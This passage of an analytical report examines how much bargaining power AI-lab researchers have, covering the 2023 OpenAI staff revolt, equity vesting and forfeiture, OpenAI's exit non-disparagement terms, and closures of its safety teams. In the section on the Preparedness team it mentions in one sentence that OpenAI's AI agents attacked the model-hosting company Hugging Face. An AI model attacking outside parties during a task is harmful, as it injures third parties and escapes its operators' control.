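The offer was less firm than it looked. The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign* reported that Microsoft's chief technology officer had publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs that matched their pay. But Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*, drawing on interviews by Business Insider, described the agreement as verbal and not legally binding. One employee doubted that Microsoft would pay for lost equity. Doing so would have cost about $25 billion, according to an estimate that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent to Nadella and Altman. The technology writer M.G. Siegler published the figure from court documents. The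 average would be roughly $32 million per employee, although employees' actual stakes were far from equal.

The staff also had money at stake in Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) considered it almost certain to fail without Altman. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, Thrive had not yet sent the money. By signing, employees could therefore both express loyalty to Altman and protect their own wealth.

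Some employees later said that money had mattered more. In interviews relayed by DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, one employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff". These remarks are anonymous and come from only a few people, and others seem to have been sincere. The research scientist Noam Brown wrote during the crisis that everyone at OpenAI was united. But some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, and Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. We therefore can't tell from the number of signatures how many people signed out of conviction rather than self-interest or fear.

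Employees who threaten to destroy a company by leaving have leverage only over people who want to preserve it. Sutskever recalled that when executives told the directors OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that a collapse could be consistent with the organisation's mission. Sutskever disagreed, and he changed sides because he feared a collapse. The remaining directors looked for an alternative and discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. They gave in only under pressure from investors as well as employees, so the revolt alone may not have been enough.

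### A revolt that defended the boss

The staff opposed their board, which was formally their employer, and suffered no known reprisals from it. In that sense, scarce workers protected themselves by acting together. But they used their power to restore the chief executive, the person best placed to punish dissent inside the company. The employee who had written the complaint about him ended up on the losing side.

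A researcher whose objection threatened the value of colleagues' shares could not count on the support that Altman received from staff. A rival might not offer all of those colleagues jobs, either. Microsoft wanted to protect its investment and, as Nadella testified, to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a competitor. It has no comparable reason to hire the colleagues of a dismissed safety researcher.

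Staff who rely on another company to hire them if they quit may also have to accept its influence. After the revolt, Altman and other insiders asked Nadella about candidates for the new board. GeekWire reported that he objected to two people with ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that a candidate he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. Nadella said the board had been free to ignore his advice.

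### What happened to Sutskever

Few employees have been as sought after as Sutskever. He had helped create AlexNet, an image-recognition system that drew many researchers to neural networks. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that he turned down $6 million at Google to join OpenAI in 2015, and that Musk called his recruitment "the linchpin" of OpenAI's success. His case is therefore a strong test of whether scarcity protects people who challenge a chief executive.

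Sutskever immediately lost his board seat, but not his job. Altman wrote in his memo that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and was discussing how Sutskever could continue to work at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) described Sutskever's future there as uncertain. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that Altman became a director again in March 2024. Sutskever was still with the company at that time.

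Sutskever left in May 2024 for a project he called "very personally meaningful". Altman praised him as one of the greatest minds of his generation. Fortune's *OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever is leaving* (2024) reported that Sutskever's successor was Pachocki, who had worked at OpenAI since 2017 and had resigned in support of Altman during the crisis.

Sutskever's loss of his board seat looks more like a result of the failed attempt to remove a chief executive than like retaliation against an employee. Altman could hardly have returned to run the company under the same board that had just dismissed him. Toner and McCauley, who did not work for OpenAI, also lost their seats, while D'Angelo, who had also voted to remove Altman, kept his. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats at first. Altman reportedly insisted that every board member who had supported his removal resign, which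 is some evidence of a wish to punish. Observer wrote that Sutskever "was removed" from the board, but in his deposition he agreed that the board had "agreed to resign".

What happened to Sutskever's role as a scientist is harder to judge. Altman had reportedly reduced his responsibilities in October 2023, a month before the vote. This was sidelining if Altman did it because Sutskever opposed his plans, but chief executives also reorganise research for ordinary reasons. Sutskever had also turned against Altman before the change. Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reported his testimony that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

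Sutskever most likely chose to leave in May, though the circumstances would have led many people to leave. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that, according to a lawyer for OpenAI, Sutskever, Altman and Brockman had tried to repair their relationship but had been estranged ever since. A chief scientist who cannot work with the chief executive has little influence, even if he keeps his title. No public evidence shows that OpenAI dismissed Sutskever or forced him to resign.

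OpenAI may have given Sutskever more time and courtesy because his skills were scarce. An ordinary manager who had secretly compiled a dossier on the chief executive would probably not have stayed another six months or received such warm public praise. Dismissing Sutskever could also have set off another crisis just as the company was trying to show investors that it was stable. But he had also been a co-founder and a director, so the gentle treatment may reflect those positions as much as his skill.

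Sutskever suffered little financially. Lightcap estimated that buying out the staff would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units, which implies that Sutskever already owned about $4 billion of equity in 2023. He testified that he had not worried about losing it. By May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion. His next company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion.

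Investors' willingness to fund Sutskever shows how good his outside options were, but not how much OpenAI lost when he left. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion at the time of the planned share sale to $852 billion by early 2026, with most of the increase coming after his departure. It might have risen even more with him, and valuation is a poor measure of scientific progress. Still, the company replaced its chief scientist from within and continued to grow. An employer can manage without a researcher who is almost unique in the labour market if that researcher has spent years training capable colleagues.

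### Pay and movement between laboratories

Competition for a small number of researchers intensified in 2025. In June, Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, and that packages that large were for a few senior leadership roles and were not simply signing bonuses. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and Bosworth had an interest in calming his own staff.

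Even by Bosworth's account, a few people could command very large sums. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. That is an average of $62.5 million a year, roughly ten times the salary Sutskever had refused at Google a decade earlier.

OpenAI responded with retention payments. In August 2025 The Verge reported that the company was giving special awards to about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of its workforce, paid in instalments over two years. The few most sought-after researchers were to get several million dollars, while engineers would typically get hundreds of thousands. Figures about the most famous researchers are therefore a poor guide to the position of an ordinary AI employee.

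California law makes it easier to accept such offers. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost all non-compete agreements, which stop people from working for a competitor after they leave. The exceptions are narrow, such as for someone who sells a business. Since 2024 the state has also treated these agreements as unenforceable wherever the employee signed them. Companies can still sue researchers who take trade secrets, such as confidential files, to a rival. Researchers elsewhere may have less freedom. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had bound some of its staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year.

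The strongest researchers can find another job almost immediately. In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, parted ways with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. OpenAI announced the same day that Zoph and two of his colleagues were coming back. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, even though he had co-founded the company with Sutskever and was its chief executive.

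These moves show that an abrupt exit need not damage a leading researcher's career. But a company that wants a researcher's technical knowledge may still hesitate to hire someone who has publicly accused an employer of recklessness, for fear of being accused next. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI when he resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within weeks, but Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety, so it had more reason than most companies to welcome him.

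High pay can also make researchers more cautious, as Emerson's account of rewards suggests. An employee who leaves OpenAI before the two years are up may forfeit the remaining instalments of the award. The award is meant to keep researchers at the company, but it also gives them a reason not to start arguments that could get them dismissed.

### If AI systems do more of the research

AI companies are trying to automate much of the work that makes their researchers valuable. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

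Both figures are Anthropic's own claims about its product, and it used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. People still supervised that work. The share of code is also a weak measure of how replaceable programmers are, since a thousand routine lines may take a person less effort than one difficult change. The rise within six months is large enough to take seriously, but it does not show that Anthropic could lose a quarter of its researchers without a noticeable effect.

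Automation could make some researchers easier to replace and others harder. Suppose a project needs ten people, eight to write code and two to decide what to try. If an AI system takes over the coding, the eight programmers lose most of their bargaining power. Each of the other two goes from a tenth of the project's human staff to half, and the company may try even harder to keep them. Those two would lose bargaining power only if AI systems also learned to choose good research questions, or if colleagues with AI tools could choose them equally well.

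The power to strike or resign together would weaken sooner. In November 2023 OpenAI's board could not have kept the company running with only the 23 employees who had not signed the letter. If AI systems could maintain the products and do much of the research, a board in the same position could hold out longer while it hired replacements. The departing staff could take their knowledge to a competitor, but the employer would keep the AI systems and the chips that run them.

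## Equity vesting and forfeiture at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's 2025 retention awards paid people to stay, and ordinary equity does the same on a larger scale. Equity often makes up most of a technology employee's pay, as Business Insider noted in an article on OpenAI's contracts. Employees normally earn it in instalments over several years, so an employer that dismisses a dissenter can take away far more than a salary.

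### Grants, cliffs and monthly vesting

A grant is a promise of equity, usually made when an employee joins, and commonly consists of stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its value is the amount by which the current share price exceeds the fixed price. An RSU is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, such as a period of service.

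Vesting typically takes four years. Most start-ups have a one-year cliff, after which the first 25% vests at once, according to Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. The rest vests monthly or quarterly.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has a grant of this kind. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that he received 14 million options in 2024 to buy shares at $1.30 each. A quarter vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. About 8.2 million were still unvested at the end of 2025. They were worth about $134 million at the share price of $17.66 that the article uses for other executives' awards. He would normally have lost all of them by leaving.

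Competition for staff has shortened vesting cliffs. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told employees in December that it would abolish it. The company wanted new recruits to feel able to try risky ideas without worrying that it might dismiss them before they owned any shares, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reported that Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer.

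At Anthropic, no equity vests for the first six months, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026. Rao had a one-year cliff in 2024, so Anthropic seems to have shortened its cliff too, unless the terms vary by position.

This is modest evidence that scarcity protects experts from retaliation, since employers needed scarce researchers badly enough to offer all new recruits better terms. It does not show how much those terms are worth to someone who loses the job.

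### What a dismissed researcher forfeits

Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million, which vest evenly over 48 months with a six-month cliff. Each monthly instalment is worth $83,333, and the first six vest together at month 6. The table shows what the researcher keeps and loses on dismissal, at the original share price and at double that price.

| Time of dismissal | Share price | Vested and kept | Forfeited |
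|---|---|---:|---:|
| Month 4 | Unchanged | $0 | $4 million |
| Month 24 | Unchanged | $2 million | $2 million |
| Month 4 | Doubled | $0 | $8 million |
| Month 24 | Doubled | $4 million | $4 million |

If employment ends at month 4, the researcher loses the whole grant, but the cliff accounts for little of the loss. Without it, four instalments worth $333,333 at the original price would have vested, and the researcher would still lose the other $3.67 million. By month 24 the cliff makes no difference. Abolishing it is worthwhile because it spares new recruits from leaving with nothing, but most of the grant remains at risk for years.

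Forfeited equity isn't a pure loss, because the researcher would have had to work for it. If the share price has not changed and another company offers the same pay, the researcher can earn the $2 million there instead. If the price has doubled, the old grant would have paid $2 million a year, while a new grant with the same original dollar value pays $1 million a year. Over the two remaining years, the researcher falls $2 million behind.

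The employer takes back the forfeited shares, worth $4 million, and can offer a successor the standard $1 million a year. A rising share price can therefore make a long-serving expert cheaper to replace, if a suitable successor exists. Forfeiture lowers R, the replacement cost in the inequality at the beginning of the report.

A large grant also strengthens quieter sanctions, such as a manager taking away a researcher's projects. Once the price has doubled, a researcher treated this way gives up $166,667 for each month earlier they resign, so many would put up with it and stay.

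More valued employees usually receive larger grants. Someone granted $20 million over the same period would forfeit $10 million at month 24 if the share price had not changed, five times as much as the researcher in the table. Being more valuable can therefore give an expert more to lose, even if it also makes dismissal less likely. But the person with the $20 million grant would also have $10 million of vested shares, enough to live on for a long time without a job if they could sell them.

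### When private shares are worth cash

Shares in a private company do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale. In a tender offer, investors or the company offer to buy shares from staff at a set price. CNBC (2024) reported that OpenAI told employees it would try to hold a tender offer about once a year, depending on how the company and the market were doing.

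Such sales often come with limits. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares from current and former staff with at least two years' service, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each could sell at most 20% of their holding, up to $2 million. An employee with $10 million in vested shares could therefore have raised only $2 million from the buyback towards the cost of a dispute.

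Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports an initial public offering (IPO) price of $83 a share. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that most employee RSUs required both four years' total service and for the offering's registration to take effect. Without an IPO, an employee could have worked all four years and still not owned those shares.

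Eligible Anthropic shareholders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company published its results for 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The timetable in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* also covers former employees and runs well into 2027. To sell after those first two opportunities, most current staff must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. A researcher who wanted the money from a sale before speaking out would need to plan months ahead.

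Anthropic's staff collectively had a lot to lose. IBTimes UK reported that the company's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, of which $50.1 billion had vested. That leaves about $48 billion in unvested options, before counting any RSUs. The filing did not show how the options were divided, but early employees and executives probably hold a large part of them.

Vesting alone does not free OpenAI's former staff from dependence on the company, which was still private in late 2026, though Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected it to list the following year. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a start-up, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up shares, which he had already earned, were a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he worried about what would happen to them. Google and Meta are listed, so their staff can sell vested shares on the open market,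 except when the company forbids employees to trade, and do not need their employer to organise a buyer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement, or signed it and then broke it. The agreement, which Vox reporter Kelsey Piper had seen, forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. The software developer Simon Willison quoted her description on his blog.

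A clause printed in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that tracked which former employees were free to speak, barred "disparaging," "derogatory" and defamatory statements that were reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. That could include even a true statement about poor safety testing. In two cases that Vox examined, the exit documents expired after seven days, and the employee had to decide by then whether to risk what might be millions of dollars.

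Under ordinary vesting, a researcher who leaves loses their unvested equity whether or not they later criticise the company. OpenAI's agreement separately penalised criticism by people who no longer worked there and had already earned their shares. The penalty also rose with the person's value to the company. A former employee with $500,000 in vested equity and another with $20 million would have signed the same promise, but the second would have lost forty times as much by breaking it.

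Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that its leaders would act responsibly as they approached artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of work). He refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He later wrote that he had wanted to remain able to criticise the company, and that the equity he was giving up was probably worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still limited what he could say.

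A secret agreement like this one works badly once even one informed person refuses to sign it. People who had signed could not admit that the agreement existed, so they could not easily warn colleagues or find out whether others objected. Kokotajlo was free to talk about it because he had refused, and according to The Decoder he disclosed the clauses to Vox. Two more former employees then spoke out, one of whom had spent almost five years on policy research at OpenAI.

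Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published documents from April 2023 that bore his signature, and Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed such documents too. Altman's signature shows that the terms had approval at the top, though it does not prove that he understood the clause, because chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

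On 23 May OpenAI reversed its policy. According to CNBC, it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing clauses, unless the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

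OpenAI's assurance covered Kokotajlo, who had expected to lose his equity. Futurism wrote that the company's claim never to have cancelled anyone's vested equity seemed to contradict his account. Both can be true if he gave up the shares expecting OpenAI to enforce its terms, but it had not yet done so.

If OpenAI's claim is true, nobody lost vested equity for criticising the company, and the agreement was a threat of retaliation that OpenAI never carried out. It applied to people who left on good terms as well as to dissenters. Former employees who believed the threat still had good reason to keep quiet, so the company would not have needed to punish them. This fits Emerson's point that someone can have power for years without using it. A count of punished critics would therefore miss most of the agreement's effect.

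### Control over share sales

A promise not to cancel someone's shares protects them less if the company can stop them from selling. OpenAI decided who could take part in its tender offers and on what terms. In at least two offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of shares, while current employees could sell $10 million (CNBC, 2024). Former employees also typically had to wait months longer to sell. With one sale a year, someone who had left with $10 million in shares would have needed about five years to sell what a current employee could sell at once, and in that time the price might fall or the company might change the rules again.

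Earlier OpenAI share sales had also penalised former employees who joined competitors, according to Fortune (2024). This weakened one of the main protections scarce researchers have, the ability to take a better job at a rival, because those who did so might find it harder to sell their OpenAI shares.

OpenAI changed these rules in June 2024 so that current and former staff could participate equally in share sales. It also withdrew a provision that some people feared would let it force them to sell back their shares at what it considered fair market value. Under the new policy, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two other Anthropic leaders who had left OpenAI could potentially take part in the late 2024 sale if they still held OpenAI shares.

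Former employees still depended on OpenAI to hold a sale, but the company could no longer disadvantage critics without breaking its own published policy and attracting a lot of attention. It changed course within about six weeks of the first reports, under pressure from employees, former employees and the press. This suggests that valued workers can win better protection as a group than any one of them could negotiate on leaving.

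In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter seeking changes that went beyond equity terms. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. According to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*, they asked companies to allow open criticism, stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress it, set up an anonymous way to report risks, and not retaliate against people who spoke out.

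### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon, 27, left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. His job was to make AI systems more capable, and he resigned because he thought both companies were doing so recklessly. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in posts Mint quoted.

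Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. Anthropic did not dismiss him, and nothing in his account suggests that it punished him. He gave up the equity by choosing to leave when he did, whereas the researchers OpenAI dismissed the following month did not choose when to leave.

The size of Coxon's grant is not public, but the worked example gives some idea of the proportions. If his equity vested evenly over four years, staying another two months would have brought him an eighth of it. People noticed the equity he missed by two months, but he would still have lost the other seven-eighths if he had left then. He could have earned that only by staying for years.

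Waiting might still have been very profitable. In April, Anthropic had bought shares from staff and other holders at $25.91 each, less than a third of the November IPO price. Coxon would have completed six months' service around the time of the IPO, when the registration condition on the company's RSUs was due to end.

Coxon could better afford to leave because he still held equity in OpenAI. Its value is unknown, and he could not sell it on an exchange, but he was not giving up everything he had earned in the industry. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had expected to lose most of his family's wealth. A researcher with the same grant as Coxon but with debts and no earlier shares would have found it much harder to leave, despite forfeiting the same amount.

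Coxon's OpenAI shares also show why the 2024 reversal matters. Under the old exit terms, a former employee who accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would have risked losing vested equity. Equity from one company can help a researcher leave another, but it can also keep them quiet if the company that issued it can take it back.

Giving up the money made Coxon more credible. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answered the common suspicion that people in AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. He still had an indirect interest in OpenAI's success, but he criticised OpenAI too, so the charge that he was talking down a competitor does not fit. His warning was about what the pressure to win might lead Anthropic to do, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors.

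### Stock options at companies that misreported their accounts

Equity may also discourage people from reporting wrongdoing while they are still employed. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances than in other years, and more than comparable companies did. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

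The sample consisted of 663 companies that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, and options increased by 14% during the alleged misconduct, according to Fortune (2017). Options granted to ordinary staff averaged 2.49% of all shares at misreporting companies over the relevant period, compared with 1.62% at the control companies.

The proposed mechanism would discourage employees from reporting fraud without the company having to threaten anyone. Companies usually misreport to make their results look better, which raises the share price. Suppose an employee has 10,000 options to buy shares at $20, and false accounts have lifted the price from $20 to $30. The options are worth $100,000 while the fraud stays hidden, but nothing if the employee reports it and the price falls back to $20.

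Call and colleagues concluded that the companies were discouraging whistleblowing, but their data on grants and allegations cannot show what managers intended or what employees knew. In a published discussion of the study, the accounting scholar Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and wanted further research to rule out other explanations. For example, a fast-growing company may grant many options because it is short of cash, and may also be under pressure to exaggerate its results. Option grants and fraud would then rise together even if nobody meant the options to discourage whistleblowing. The lack of allegations may also mean that employees did not notice the misconduct or reported it privately.

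*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) summarises a later study that offers a different view of employee equity. The results suggested that those who monitor companies pay closer attention to the quality of financial reporting when ordinary employees receive substantial equity. If so, large grants could coincide with better oversight as well as with more reason for employees to stay silent.

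Employees who own shares may have a reason to report problems early. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents the argument that shareholders' long-term wealth depends partly on stopping fraud before it gets out of control. This argument seems most persuasive for employees who cannot sell for years, because those who expect to sell soon would be better off if the scandal broke after they sold.

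The study of misreporting only partly applies to AI companies. Exposing false accounts destroys the value those accounts created, but a warning about dangerous AI may not lower the share price. Coxon's announcement drew more than 115 million views, and two months later Anthropic sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Investors may have doubted his warning, or thought it mattered less than the company's growth. A researcher with evidence that could delay a product or bring in regulators would threaten colleagues' equity more directly and give them more reason for resentment.

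### Whether a rival would replace the lost equity

The handful of researchers who command offers on the scale of $250 million probably need not fear forfeiture, because a competitor will make up the loss. Companies do sometimes compensate new recruits for equity they leave behind, and an employer that will pay $250 million for one researcher could easily add a few million more.

It is less convincing for others. In the worked example, if the share price had doubled, a rival would have to add $2 million to a standard grant to replace the equity lost by the researcher dismissed at month 24. A company may pay that to recruit someone who has a good job, but it has less reason to do so for someone who has already been dismissed and can't use the option of staying as leverage. It is unclear whether Microsoft's 2023 offer to OpenAI's staff covered lost equity, because Altman's return meant the offer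 was never tested.

Some researchers leave before they have built up much equity. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left Anthropic after about five months to join Mira Murati's start-up (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*). If he had the same one-year cliff as Anthropic's finance chief, he left with no vested Anthropic shares. The move shows how freely a well-known researcher can change employers, but his reasons were unclear and his terms are not public, so it does not show that anyone compensated him for equity he gave up.

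Compensation that fully covers forfeited shares on the day of a move may fall short later. A researcher who left Anthropic in April 2026 and forfeited 100,000 unvested shares would have lost $2.59 million at that month's sale price, which a rival could have matched. By the IPO in November, the lost shares would have been worth $8.3 million. The researcher would have been $5.7 million worse off unless the rival's shares had risen in the same way. If Anthropic's price had fallen instead, the move would have looked fortunate, but a person deciding whether to speak has to weigh the risk without knowing which way the price will move.

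A replacement grant usually has to vest too. The researcher who was halfway through a four-year grant would start over, possibly with a new cliff. If they then found something wrong at the new company, they would have to raise it when dismissal would cost them the most.

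## Closures of OpenAI's safety teams and how easily safety staff are replaced

A rival is more likely to compensate a researcher for lost equity if the researcher will improve its products. That favours capability researchers, who make AI systems more powerful, over safety staff, who study, test or reduce the systems' risks. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on safety or on the company's mission. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also closed a fourth, which the company denies.

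### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

The Superalignment team worked to ensure that AI systems more intelligent than people would still act according to human values. OpenAI expected the team to solve the problem within four years, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

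Leike complained that the Superalignment team was short of computing power. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never received the amount OpenAI had promised. When he left, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Experiments on large AI models need many chips, so a company can stall a research team by giving the chips to someone else, without changing anyone's pay or title. This would be sidelining if managers did it because the team had objected to their plans. But Leike's public complaint was about priorities, and a company that simply preferred to use its chips for products would have treated uncritical safety researchers the same way.

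Leike became co-lead of the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work, followed him there in August 2024. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November and later joined Mira Murati's start-up. These leaders had good job options elsewhere, and OpenAI lost two of them to a direct competitor.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on AI governance and preparing for artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. OpenAI disbanded his team, and other departments absorbed it. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for the technology it was trying to build. Obsolete reported that he cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving and that, unlike Sam Altman, he had called for cooperation with China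 on AI safety.

Brundage said he could be more effective outside the company, and nothing in his account suggests that OpenAI forced him out. PC Gamer reported that his colleague Rosie Campbell resigned soon afterwards and gave the team's closure as one reason. A company can therefore lose critics by closing their team, even if it doesn't ask any of them to leave.

### Preparedness and Mission Alignment

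OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to track and find ways to reduce catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its first head was Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor. In July 2024 the company moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

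The move came days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because there is no public sign that Mądry had objected to anything or been in contact with the senators.

His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team. He wrote that years of management had taken him away from coding and that he wanted to build things again. OpenAI said it had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put decisions about safeguards under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms.

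OpenAI later decided it needed a head of preparedness after all. In December 2025 it advertised the job with base pay of up to $555,000, and two months later it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role", according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

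About six months after that, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July 2026. A few weeks earlier, the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Dent (2026) described the closure as part of a restructuring in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

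Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The two accounts disagree over whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro moved to work on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos.

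Scandinaro's case is a useful test because OpenAI had just said how rare it thought he was. If the Financial Times was right, his scarcity may have helped him stay at the company, but it did not save the unit he had come to run. Jain's predecessor as head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also left that summer, during what PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) called a larger leadership shake-up.

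Despite its name, Mission Alignment had a different role from the other teams. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted by Ftrain, described the team's job as communicating that mission to the public and to employees. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had transferred all seven members to other teams.

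The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". In *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, Panda (2026) quoted him as saying that he would keep working towards the same mission. By August he had left the company. No public dispute preceded the closure, and the loss of seven people who explained the mission does not show how OpenAI treats research on dangerous AI.

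### Losing influence in a reorganisation

A reorganisation can take away a dissenter's influence without changing their salary, title or equity. For example, a team of ten might conclude that a new model is unsafe, and its head might object to the chief executive. If the company then moves two members to each of five product groups, all ten keep their jobs, but each pair reports to a manager whose deadline depends on the launch. Each pair may also see only part of the problem, and nobody is assigned to put the parts together. Constantin criticised the changes to Preparedness for this reason, writing that no single team now had the whole picture.

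The ten also lose one another's support. Wee and colleagues found alliances useful against abusive bosses, but alliances are harder to form when former teammates work for different managers.

None of this proves retaliation, because companies reorganise for many other reasons. A team may not last once its leaders resign, as both of Superalignment's did. Safety researchers in a product group may also influence the product more than a separate team that sees it just before launch.

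OpenAI has also closed at least one team that did not work on safety. In November 2026 it broke up its robotics team and moved the staff into larger research and product groups, according to Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. The company said its general models could now handle robotics tasks without a separate organisation. It was also trying to control spending, and Altman had told employees to drop "side quests". Nobody has suggested that OpenAI was punishing the roboticists for dissent, so a team's closure alone does not show that the company was retaliating against its members.

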